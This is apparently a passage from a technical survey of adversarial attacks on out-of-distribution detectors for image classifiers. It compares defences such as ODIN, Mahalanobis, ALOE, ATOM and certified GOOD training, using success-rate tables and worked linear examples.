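Song and colleagues attacked the autoencoder by minimising $\lambda \, D_h(x) + \ell_{xent}(f(x), T)$, where $D_h$ is the detector's score. The same objective works for any detector $h$ that has such a score. For ODIN, $D_h$ measures low confidence, and for the Mahalanobis detector, it is the distance to the nearest class. Carlini and Wagner's penalty against MagNet disappeared once an image had passed the detector, but this term continues to affect the optimisation, so a poor choice of the weight $\lambda$ can waste much of the budget.

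The next table gives their target success rates on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and a budget of 8.

| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 58.4% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 99.5% | 96.3% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 45.8% | 35.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.6% | 93.6% | 87.1% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
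| Deep-SVDD | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 59.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 71.2% | 21.8% |

For digits and photographs, 17 of the 20 combinations exceed 96%, and the lowest is 87.1%. None of these detectors offers real protection against an attacker who knows about the detector and starts from an ordinary picture.

Attacks that started from noise often failed, but success depended on the detector. Those starting from Gaussian noise succeeded almost every time against ODIN and Deep-SVDD and never against the Mahalanobis detector. That detector also rejected all the unmodified noise, so the features it computes for noise probably lie far from every class. It is unknown whether PGD failed to find a successful perturbation within the budget of 8 or none exists.

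Some detectors failed without any attack. The Mahalanobis detector let through only 7.3% of unmodified ImageNet pictures and 10.8% of those from VOC12, but 76.5% of the internet photographs. The photographs are unlabelled, so some may show CIFAR-10 classes, but that can't be the main reason so many got through, because ODIN let through only 30.3% of them and Outlier Exposure 24.6%.

Changing the network could matter just as much. Outlier Exposure rejected all Gaussian noise with a wide residual network but accepted 99.5% of it with a DenseNet. Blurring or geometrically distorting VOC12 and ImageNet pictures made the Mahalanobis detector accept about five times as many of them, and an attacker could do this without access to gradients.

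### Adversarial training improves one half of the system

The classifiers in that test were not robust themselves. When Song and colleagues replaced them with an adversarially trained network, attacks became much harder, but most of the detectors became worse at their original task. The table gives the results for ImageNet pictures with an attack budget of 8.

| Detector | Unmodified images that pass, ordinary training | Unmodified images that pass, adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
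|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% | 72.8% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2% | 58.6% | 97.1% | 39.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 46.0% | 87.1% | 41.0% |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6% | 58.6% | 99.5% | 41.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1% | 68.6% | 100.0% | 32.5% |

Deep-SVDD does not use the classifier, so its pass rate for unmodified images stays the same. The other four detectors passed two to six times as many of these images. Song and colleagues plotted the features of both networks and found that CIFAR-10 images formed separate groups in the ordinary network but overlapped with the OOD images in the robust one. Adversarial training trains a network to ignore small details, and some of those details apparently help distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

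Most of the drop in attack success comes from the classifier, since the attack succeeded 41.5% of the time with Deep-SVDD in place, close to the rate for a similar network with no detector. ODIN seems to add more. It passed 72.8% of the unmodified pictures but only 49.2% of the attacked ones, probably because the attack left many pictures between their original class and the target, with too little confidence in either to pass. ODIN is therefore a real obstacle to an attacker who wants a particular class, but one who would accept any class could do better by submitting the picture unchanged.

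### Adding a background class

A classifier can also learn rejection as an answer. Sehwag and colleagues added an eleventh class, called the background class, to a CIFAR-10 network and trained it on OOD images. They perturbed these images during training, just as ordinary adversarial training perturbs the familiar ones. The loss is

$$\alpha \, \tilde{\ell}(x_{in}, y) + (1-\alpha) \, \tilde{\ell}(x_{OOD}, y_b)$$

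where $\tilde{\ell}$ is the adversarial training loss, $y$ the correct label of a familiar image, $y_b$ the background class and $\alpha$ the balance between the two. The second term brings in the mushrooms that ordinary adversarial training leaves out. The rejection rule is now part of the classifier, so a standard white-box attack automatically takes it into account.

The network was trained on 5,000 images from one OOD source, the same number as for each CIFAR-10 class. In a further test, it was trained on four sources at once, with a separate background class for each. The next table shows target success rates for random targets and a budget of 8.

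| OOD images in training | CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | MNIST | ImageNet | VOC12 | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 5.1% | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% |
| MNIST | 24.4% | 0% | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | 21.2% | 5.5% | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| VOC12 | 23.6% | 5.1% | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Internet photographs | 23.2% | 6.6% | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
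| All four | 21.1% | 0% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

Adding ImageNet pictures to the training data cut the success rate of attacks made from other ImageNet pictures from 44.9% to 7.4%. Accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images dropped by at most 1 percentage point with one source of added pictures and by 3.1 points with all four. Robustness on CIFAR-10 images hardly changed.

How far the protection extends depends on the source of the training images. Training on VOC12 pictures helped against ImageNet pictures and noise, but training on internet photographs did little against VOC12 or ImageNet pictures. The network learned to reject almost all attacked internet photographs, so it may have relied on features particular to that collection, such as how large photographs look after shrinking, rather than features shared by unfamiliar images in general.

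VOC12 was the hardest photographic source to defend against. Attacks from it still succeeded 31.6% of the time after training on all four sources. Its remaining classes include cows and buses, which resemble CIFAR-10's horses and trucks, so the boundary between "familiar" and "background" has to separate similar images.

With a perturbation budget of 16, the same network was fooled by 80.2% of VOC12 pictures, 49.0% of ImageNet pictures and about 51% of noise images. It had presumably been trained on smaller perturbations, but an attacker can use a larger budget. Sehwag and colleagues present the method as a first step and name robustness to all OOD inputs as the main unsolved problem.

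### Training the detector against attacks on both sides

An attacker can also try to make a detector reject familiar images, for instance so that a car ignores a real stop sign. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, consider both kinds of attack. Their method, ALOE, trains the classifier on perturbed familiar images with their correct labels and on perturbed OOD images with even probabilities as the goal:

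$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_\delta \left[-\log p_\theta(x+\delta)_y\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x_{OOD}} \max_\delta \left[\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(x_{OOD}+\delta), U\big)\right]$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution over the classes, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy. The OOD training images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, excluding those that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

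The test used the network's gradients to perturb the images, pushing its predictions towards even probabilities on familiar images and towards high confidence on OOD images. The threshold had to let 95% of the familiar images pass, so lowering the network's confidence on them also lowered the threshold. The table shows the share of OOD images that passed, averaged over six datasets of textures, scenes and house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

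| Training and detector | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure with ODIN | 4.17% | 99.02% | 100.00% |
| Adversarial training on familiar images only | 66.99% | 98.44% | 99.96% |
| ALOE | 5.47% | 53.99% | 82.53% |
| ALOE with ODIN | 4.48% | 41.59% | 78.46% |

Changing each pixel by a single level ruined the best ordinary detector. Adversarial training on familiar images alone didn't help, and the resulting model also detected unmodified OOD images poorly, which agrees with Song and colleagues' findings. ALOE did much better against one-level changes and kept 93.89% classification accuracy, compared with 94.08% for ordinary training. When pixels could change by four levels, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, ALOE missed most OOD images.

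The attack was white-box but only partly adaptive. It targeted the plain class probabilities and left out ODIN's temperature scaling and input perturbation, so ALOE with ODIN might do worse against an attack that includes both.

The task makes a large difference. With German traffic signs as the familiar images, ALOE with ODIN missed 0.69% of the attacked OOD images at a budget of 1 and 13.85% at a budget of 4. Traffic signs look much more alike than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so a network can separate them from other pictures more easily.

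### Choosing better outliers for training

Most pictures in a huge web collection are easy to recognise as unfamiliar, so training on them helps the network little. The same group's next method, *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), therefore selects harder ones. Like the 2019 experiment, it uses a background class. Before each round of training on CIFAR-10, it samples 400,000 web pictures and ranks them by the probability the network gives to that class. It skips the lowest 12.5%, which may include pictures of CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and ships, and trains on the next 100,000. It perturbs half of each training batch with a budget of 8.

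The test attack perturbed only the OOD images, again within a budget of 8. It was adaptive, since it directly lowered the background probability, but it did not target a particular one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the share of OOD images that passed, averaged over the same six datasets.

| Method | No attack | Attack with budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 3.66% | 99.94% |
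| Background class, 5,000 OOD images | 25.03% | 99.98% |
| ATOM without selection | 2.65% | 44.31% |
| ATOM without perturbed images | 1.87% | 99.90% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 20.55% |

Training on perturbed images accounts for most of the improvement, and selecting harder ones halves the remaining failures. Under a stronger attack with 100 PGD steps and five random restarts, ATOM's failure rate rose to 26.88%, and on CIFAR-100 it was 45.11%.

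The second row is a retest of the background-class idea, and its 99.98% is far above the 7.4% that Sehwag and colleagues measured for ImageNet pictures. Part of the difference comes from the attacker's goal, because if 7.4% of images can reach a class picked at random, up to ten times as many might reach at least one of ten classes. Chen and colleagues also used a different network, different OOD images and training attacks of only five steps. The two figures don't contradict each other, but the retest shows that the 2019 remedy is fragile.

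ATOM's results vary widely around their average, depending on the test set. Two of the six test sets come from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. For one, Chen and colleagues cut a 32×32 patch from each photograph, and for the other they shrank the whole photograph to that size. Under attack, 0.38% of the patches got past the detector, compared with 52.76% of the shrunken photographs. An attacker could therefore succeed about half the time, rather than almost never, by shrinking photographs instead of cropping them. Without an attack, the detector missed less than 1% of either set, so ordinary testing would not reveal the weakness.

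### Should a detector reject a perturbed cat?

Studies disagree about what a detector should do with a familiar image that someone has perturbed to fool the classifier. Chen and colleagues argue that the detector should accept it, because a small perturbation doesn't change what the image shows. When they attacked only the CIFAR-10 classifier, with a perturbation budget of 1, the detectors they tested rejected between 4% and 13% of the images. That is about what one would expect for unperturbed images with a threshold set to reject 5% of them.

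In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) hold that a detector should catch in-distribution images that have been adversarially perturbed. They tested 16 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. The attacks perturbed in-distribution test images and targeted only the classifier, so they were not adaptive. No attack started from an OOD image.

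The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen clean image as more familiar than a randomly chosen attacked one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for six of the detectors with a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. PGD and the one-step attack had a perturbation budget of 4, while DeepFool instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer.

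| Detector | PGD | One-step gradient attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| ODIN | 0.91% | 72.56% | 65.46% |
| Energy score | 0.12% | 74.42% | 63.79% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% |

An AUROC close to zero means the detector almost always rated the attacked images as more familiar than the clean ones. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score after the image has crossed the decision boundary, and detectors based on confidence or logits rate images with higher scores as more familiar. Attacked OOD images evaded ODIN in 2019 for the same reason.

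The two Mahalanobis detectors recognised PGD images very well, presumably because PGD moves the features somewhere that no real class occupies, but this doesn't make them robust. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector was no better than guessing against the other two attacks in the table. When Song and colleagues included the Mahalanobis distance in the attack's objective, 87% to 97% of attacks starting from digits and photographs succeeded. Lorenz and colleagues recommend a four-level roadmap that ends with tests against adaptive attacks, but they ask designers of new detectors to complete at least the first level, a test with standard attacks.

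### Guaranteed low confidence around unfamiliar images

A certificate's guarantee does not depend on which attack is used. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train a network so that its confidence is provably low on an OOD image and on every image within a small distance of it. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of each pixel and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could have.

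The two-pixel network from the certified training example shows how this works. Suppose that the image (0.6, 0.5) is now an unfamiliar one, again with a budget of 0.1. The first hidden unit's output lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and the second's between 0 and 0.3. Class A's lead, which is the first output minus twice the second minus 0.1, can therefore be no higher than 1.0 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9. In general, if $u_{kl}$ is the upper limit on how far logit $k$ can exceed logit $l$, then

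$$\mathrm{confidence} \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

For class A, this gives a limit of 1/(1 + e^{−0.9}), or 71%, and the limit for class B is lower. The true maximum is lower still, at 62%, because the two hidden units cannot reach their most favourable values at the same time. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector would reject this image after any perturbation within the budget.

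GOOD trains the classifier normally on familiar images while minimising a similar bound for 50 million web pictures. For CIFAR-10, enforcing the guarantee only on the easier web pictures in each batch, and training for low confidence without a guarantee on the rest, worked better because the collection still contains pictures of CIFAR-10's classes. One such network guarantees that its confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee stays below 22.7% under any attack within a budget of about 2.6. An Outlier Exposure network also had low confidence on the original photograph, but an attack within the same budget made it overconfident.

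These guarantees barely reduced accuracy, unlike certified training for classification, which left the CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 comparison with 66.2% accuracy. The difference makes sense because GOOD requires a flat response only around unfamiliar images, so the network can still learn detailed boundaries between familiar ones. The certificates also extended to datasets absent from training. For example, a network trained on digits and web pictures could separate handwritten letters from digits. But, as with certified training, a defender has to compute the bound separately for each image.

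*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a small network, certified to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, with an ordinary classifier that chooses the class. The combination keeps the classifier's accuracy and prevents confidence from growing without limit far from the training data. Franco and colleagues instead use diffusion denoising to certify detection in terms of $L_2$ distance. Their method needs no extra training and works with any type of network. They report average improvements over earlier methods of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 across the usual detection measures.

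Certified detectors are limited mainly by the size of the perturbations they can handle. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that they cannot compete with adversarially trained detectors at the common perturbation budget of 8/255, about three times the budget GOOD used for CIFAR-10.

Newer methods have therefore continued to train on attacks. *RODEO* (2025) trains on outliers adapted to the familiar data. Its detection score on CIFAR-10 was 87.4 without an attack and 70.2 under 1,000 steps of PGD. Without adversarial training, the same method's score fell from 93.1 to 0.0 under attack, which suggests that the attack targeted the detection score itself. The results again varied with the data, from 94.6 under attack on MNIST to 14.9 on MVTec, which contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects. *HALO* trains for robustness to attacks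 on the classifier and the detector together, and its tests include attacks of different strengths and attacks transferred from other networks.

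## Why the starting image matters for some defences and not for others

On an adversarially trained MNIST network, starting from an ImageNet photograph instead of a digit raises the attacker's success rate from 1.5% to 97.2%. On an MNIST network protected by MagNet, the same switch lowers it from 32.3% to 0.8%. The table compares all the cases, using figures from Sehwag and colleagues. It gives target success rates for random targets, except in the ODIN row, which gives the share of attacked images that passed the detector at a perturbation budget of 8. Budgets differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

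| Defence | Network | In-distribution images | OOD images, lowest to highest source | Who gains from OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | Nobody |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 98.1% | 98.1% to 100% | Nobody |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | Nobody |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 85.1% | 3.1% to 96.1% | Depends on the source |
| Logit pairing | ImageNet | 99.4% | 48.5% to 100% | Nobody, except the defender on noise |
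| Adversarial training | MNIST | 1.5% | 95.4% to 100% | Attacker |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 5.1% to 87.9% | Attacker, except on digits |
| Certified training | MNIST | 0.6% | 58.4% to 79.0% | Attacker |
| Certified training | CIFAR-10 | 15.1% | 3.9% to 29.1% | Attacker, except on digits |
| MagNet | MNIST | 32.3% | 0.0% to 1.2% | Defender |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 18.0% to 97.3% | Attacker slightly, except on digits |
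| ODIN detector | CIFAR-10 | No equivalent | 0% to 81.6% | Not comparable |
| Diffusion purification | Any | Not measured for targets | Not measured | Unknown |

Feature squeezing on small images and logit pairing fail against nearly every attack, so the starting image makes hardly any difference. Starting from an out-of-distribution image helps the attacker against adversarial and certified training, but it helps the defender when the defence is MagNet on MNIST.

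### When nearly every attack succeeds

As with feature squeezing, success rates near 100% can hide a difference between starting images. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks starting from ImageNet photographs succeeded 2.5 times as often as those starting from CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 1, 2.0 times as often at 8 and 1.3 times as often at 16. This advantage seems to shrink as the attack gets stronger.

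The gap between CIFAR-10 images and the other starting images doesn't shrink as the budget grows if we compare the odds, meaning successes per failure. At a budget of 8, the odds are 0.30 (22.9 to 77.1) for CIFAR-10 images and 0.81 for ImageNet photographs, which is 2.7 times as high. The factor for ImageNet is 2.5 at a budget of 1 and 2.7 at 16. For internet photographs it stays between 2.7 and 2.9, and for VOC12 it rises from 2.8 to 5.3.

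Attacks from ImageNet's own images succeed against the logit-pairing network 99.4% of the time. If the same factor of 2.7 applied there, OOD photographs would reach 99.8%, a difference too small to notice. The measured rates were 99.9% to 100%. There is no reason why the factor should carry over from one defence to another, but the calculation shows that equal success rates near 100% are weak evidence of equal difficulty. The smaller perturbations that OOD images needed against feature squeezing also suggest this.

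The ceiling explains only why some defences show no gap. It can't explain why robust training produces such a large one.

### Margins around familiar and unfamiliar images

A linear classifier makes the usual explanation concrete. It computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and reports class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. An attacker who wants class B moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. Pixel $i$ contributes a change of $\epsilon |w_i|$, so the total is

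$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Suppose three pixels have weights of 2, −1 and 1, and $b = -1$. The weights have an $L_1$ norm of 4, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift the score by 0.4. A familiar image with pixels (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) scores 0.9 before the attack and 0.5 after it, so it stays in class A. An unfamiliar image with pixels (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) scores only 0.1. The attacker changes it to (0.5, 0.6, 0.3), which scores −0.3 and belongs to class B.

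The smallest budget that changes the answer is the score's absolute value divided by $\lVert w \rVert_1$, here 0.225 for the familiar image and 0.025 for the unfamiliar one. Robust training pushes familiar images far enough from the boundary that changes within the budget don't alter the answer. It doesn't control where the unfamiliar image ends up, which may well be close to the boundary.

In a neural network, the slope also varies between inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives the general rule that no $L_2$ perturbation smaller than an image's margin divided by the network's Lipschitz constant can change the image's class. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how steeply the margin can change. An unfamiliar image can therefore be vulnerable because its margin is small or because the network is steep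 around it. If the unfamiliar image also scored 0.9 but the local slope were 10 instead of 4, an attack with a budget of 0.1 would shift the score by 1.0 and change the class.

Robust training controls both quantities only near the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the goal as predictions that are stable around typical data, not necessarily across all possible inputs. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the average worst-case loss on familiar images is below $E$, their average confidence under the worst perturbation is above $e^{-E}$. With $E = 0.5$, it is above about 61%. This bound does not cover unfamiliar images, because the training loss does not include them. When Chen, Yeh and colleagues applied a one-step perturbation to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network,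 confidence shifted more on OOD images than on CIFAR-10 images.

The background-class experiment comes closest to directly testing whether the starting image matters. Training on perturbed ImageNet pictures made attacks from other ImageNet pictures much less successful, while training on digits barely did, so the extra class by itself did little. The defence mostly protected against attacks that started from images like those used in training. *HALO* reaches the same conclusion from a small constructed example, and argues that broad robustness requires training on attacks against both familiar and unfamiliar images.

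### Where confidence predicts success and where it doesn't

If OOD images are vulnerable because their margins are small, the network should be less confident on them before any attack. Sehwag and colleagues recorded this confidence for each image source. The table shows it for the four robustly trained networks, with the attack's success rate in brackets.

| Source | Adversarial training, MNIST | Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
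|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 (1.5%) | 0.81 (5.1%) | 0.97 (0.6%) | 0.48 (3.9%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 (97.6%) | 0.93 (22.9%) | 0.88 (67.2%) | 0.27 (15.1%) |
| ImageNet | 0.79 (97.2%) | 0.74 (44.9%) | 0.88 (72.1%) | 0.40 (23.4%) |
| VOC12 | 0.76 (99.3%) | 0.75 (54.9%) | 0.89 (68.7%) | 0.38 (26.4%) |
| Internet photographs | 0.74 (95.4%) | 0.74 (46.3%) | 0.89 (58.4%) | 0.43 (19.8%) |
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 (100%) | 0.52 (87.9%) | 0.91 (79.0%) | 0.31 (29.1%) |

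Much of the evidence fits the prediction that attacks succeed more often when they start from images on which the network is less confident. The first three networks are most confident on the kind of image they were trained on, and attacks from photographs succeed more often than attacks from those images. On the certified CIFAR-10 network, the five OOD sources follow the predicted order exactly. The logit-pairing network is most confident on noise, the only source that resisted attack.

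Two results don't fit the idea that images are harder to attack when the network is more confident on them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is less confident on digits than on CIFAR-10 images, yet digits are harder to attack. Both MNIST networks are more confident on noise than on any photograph, but noise is the easiest starting point for an attack.

Sehwag and colleagues give the certified CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-10 images as 0.27 in one place and 0.57 in another, so the correct value is uncertain. These images were neither the easiest to attack, as expected from the lower value, nor the hardest, as expected from the higher one.

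Confidence is a rough measure of the margin. In the linear example, multiplying all the weights and $b$ by ten raises the unfamiliar image's score from 0.1 to 1 and its confidence from 52% to 73%. The slope also grows tenfold, so a budget of 0.025 still changes the class.

### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows how a network can assign high confidence to inputs unlike its training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. Multiplying an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$ eventually moves it into one region, where it stays. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow linearly with $\alpha$, so for almost any $x$ the confidence approaches 1.

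Suppose there are two classes and, in that last region, the top class's logit exceeds the other's by $0.5\alpha - 1$. The confidence is then 50% at $\alpha = 2$, 98% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.99% at $\alpha = 20$. It rises only because the gap between the logits keeps growing linearly with $\alpha$.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have limits. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how far they had to scale up random noise before ordinary networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 for MNIST, so an MNIST network reaches that confidence just outside the valid pixel range. When they clipped the scaled noise back to that range, confidence stayed above 95% for 98.7% of the MNIST images and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 images.

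This may explain the noise result on the MNIST networks in the 2019 comparison. Their confidence of 0.91 to 0.92 may come from extrapolation, and the slope may be steep enough for an attack to reverse the answer. But Hein and colleagues studied ordinarily trained networks and a smoother kind of noise, and nobody seems to have measured the slope around noise on the robust networks.

They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise, with and without perturbing it. The table shows mean confidence for CIFAR-10 networks. The attack perturbed the noise to raise confidence in any class, within a budget of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale.

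| Training | Noise | Perturbed noise | CIFAR-100 photographs | Perturbed CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.764 | 1.000 |
| With noise | 0.100 | 0.985 | 0.761 | 1.000 |
| With perturbed noise | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.764 | 0.633 |

Training on plain noise lowered the network's confidence on noise but left it vulnerable to slightly perturbed noise. Training on perturbed noise removed that vulnerability without raising the test error, which was 8.44% compared with 8.87% for ordinary training, but it did not protect against attacks that started from CIFAR-100 photographs. The drop to 0.633 complicates the margin argument, since this network never trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Some protection can evidently extend to inputs the training did not cover, but it is hard to predict which ones.

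### When distance helps the defender

MagNet is the exception on MNIST because it measures how far an image is from its autoencoder's reconstruction. A photograph starts far above the detection threshold, and a pixel budget limits how much an attacker can reduce that distance.

Starting from an image far from normal data makes an attack harder only if the defence measures a quantity that a small perturbation can't change much. A confidence detector also scores unfamiliarity, but pushing an image into the target class raises the confidence it measures. It also matters how the defence measures distance. MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder reproduces photographs of any subject, so by its measure mushrooms are no farther from normal data than ships are, and OOD photographs are no worse as starting images.

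On MNIST, robust training stops attacks that start from digits and MagNet stops attacks that start from photographs, so a defender might combine them. The published tests don't cover this combination. An attacker could look for starting images that might get past both, such as white letters on a black background.

### Attacks that stall

A low success rate may also mean that PGD got stuck. This is the most likely explanation for the 3.1% success rate against feature squeezing on ImageNet when starting from digits, and a possible one for the 48.5% against logit pairing when starting from noise.

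Mosbach and colleagues show how to recognise a stalled attack. They ran 10,000 restarts around single MNIST images and plotted the final losses. A loss above −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, guarantees that the attack succeeded, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and at least one of the other nine must have a higher one. For some images, only a few restarts exceeded this value.

A tester could draw the same plot for OOD images, using the loss on the target class. An attack is certain to have succeeded if this loss is below −ln 0.5 (about 0.69), because the target class then has more than half of the probability. If the restarts end at widely scattered losses, the loss surface is uneven and a single run is unreliable. The network is more likely to be robust there if thousands of restarts end at nearly the same high loss.

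Stalling can distort a gap in either direction. For example, if PGD stalls on in-distribution images, OOD images look more dangerous than they are. The MNIST gaps for robust training are largely safe from this distortion, because of Wong and Kolter's proof and because similar networks have withstood attacks with many restarts, but there is no comparable evidence for the CIFAR-10 gaps.

### Noise images behave almost like one image

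Success rates vary more when the starting image is noise than when it comes from any other source. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the success rate from noise for least-likely targets rose from 6.1% to 100% when the budget doubled.

A linear classifier provides a possible explanation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that all the weights have the same size $a$. The noise varies independently across pixel values with a standard deviation of 50, so its effects on the score largely cancel, and the scores of noise images have a standard deviation of $50 \sqrt{3072}\,a$, or about $2{,}770a$. An attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8 can shift the score by $8 \times 3072\,a$, or about $24{,}600a$. This is nearly nine times the standard deviation, so the attack tends to succeed on all the noise images or none. The scores of photographs vary much more because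 neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together.

If that also holds for the real network, a class is reachable from nearly all noise images or from nearly none. A random target is one of nine classes, so success rates should lie near multiples of one ninth. The measured rates are 11.0% at a budget of 1 (one ninth is 11.1%), 88.6% at 8 (eight ninths is 88.9%) and 100% at 16. The class still out of reach at a budget of 8 would be the least-likely one, which attacks reached only 6.1% of the time. The 79.0% on the certified MNIST network is close to seven ninths (77.8%), but the 29.1% on the certified CIFAR-10 network lies between two ninths (22.2%) and three ninths (33.3%).

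Sehwag and colleagues don't break these results down by class, so this is an inference from the totals. If it is right, the 87.9% behind the "4×" figure is a count of reachable classes, eight out of nine, so it is misleading to compare it with the share of CIFAR-10 images that an attack succeeds on. The high confidence on noise that contradicted the margin argument would also amount to about one observation per network.

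### Why digits are weak starting points

Digits were less effective starting images than CIFAR-10's own images for attacks on both robust CIFAR-10 networks and on MagNet's CIFAR-10 version. They worked well against feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 and against logit pairing. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that the structure of digits explains the weaker results, but this has not been tested.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues provide independent evidence that digits resist perturbation. Their detector perturbs each submitted image to lower the network's confidence and rejects the image if the confidence falls too far. This should catch more OOD images if their confidence is fragile. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to pass 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of CIFAR-100 images that got through fell from 44.9% to 30.9%, and the share of house numbers fell from 38.5% to 22.9%. But the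 share rose from 19.7% to 27.8% for MNIST digits and from 22.5% to 27.1% for textures. The effect depends partly on the confidence score. With a different score, the share fell for textures and rose only from 12.5% to 13.2% for digits. Digits were the only source whose share rose with both scores.

One possible cause is clipping, which keeps every pixel within the valid range from black to white. Most pixels in a digit are already at one end of that range, so they can move in only one direction. In the three-pixel example, an attacker lowers the score by darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second. If the pixels are 0, 0 and 1 (black, black and white), the first can't get any darker, and the score falls by 0.2 instead of 0.4. If the attack would brighten about as many black pixels as it would darken, clipping has roughly the same effect as halving the budget.

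No published experiment isolates the effect of clipping, but the existing figures suggest that it is too small to be the whole explanation. If it were, digits attacked with a budget of 16 should do about as well as other images attacked with a budget of 8. The digits reached 11.9%, compared with 22.9% for CIFAR-10 images and 44.9% for ImageNet photographs. Compressing the digits' pixel values into the range from 16 to 239 before the attack would remove the clipping and show how much of the difference it causes.

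Another possibility is that digits contain too little for an attacker to exploit. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish robust features, which are strongly tied to the class, from non-robust ones, which help predict the class but are easy for an attacker to alter. In their model, OOD images lack the robust feature but share the non-robust ones with the training data.

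In a simple example, a classifier gives one robust feature a weight of 1 and each of 20 non-robust features a weight of 0.05. A familiar image has a robust feature of 1 and non-robust features of 0.2, so it scores 1.2. An OOD image with the same non-robust features but no robust feature scores 0.2. If an attacker can lower every non-robust feature by 0.5, both scores drop by 0.5. The familiar image still scores 0.7 and keeps its class, but the OOD image falls below zero, to −0.3, and changes class. If the attacker could lower only five of the 20 features in a plain image, however, the score would drop by 0.125, and an image that started at 0.2 would keep its class.

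Lee and colleagues tested whether different datasets share non-robust features. They added unrelated images to the adversarial training of CIFAR-10 networks and taught the networks to give every class equal probability on those images. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 50.4% to 53.7% with house numbers, 53.9% with Simpsons characters and 53.3% with fashion products. In a ten-class ImageNet task, scenes raised it from 49.0% to 59.9%, while VisDA-17, a set of objects without backgrounds, raised it only to 55.3%. Lee and colleagues hypothesize that non-robust features come from the complexity of natural images, so digits would have few of them.

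The evidence for that last step is weak. Fashion products did only slightly worse than the other pictures on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet datasets differ in more than their backgrounds, and the tests did not include digits. The method also helped less against stronger attacks. With a large collection of web pictures, it raised accuracy by 6.9 points under 100-step PGD but by 1.7 under AutoAttack. All these attacks started from ordinary test images, so the results show that datasets share features but don't measure how easily an attacker can exploit an OOD image.

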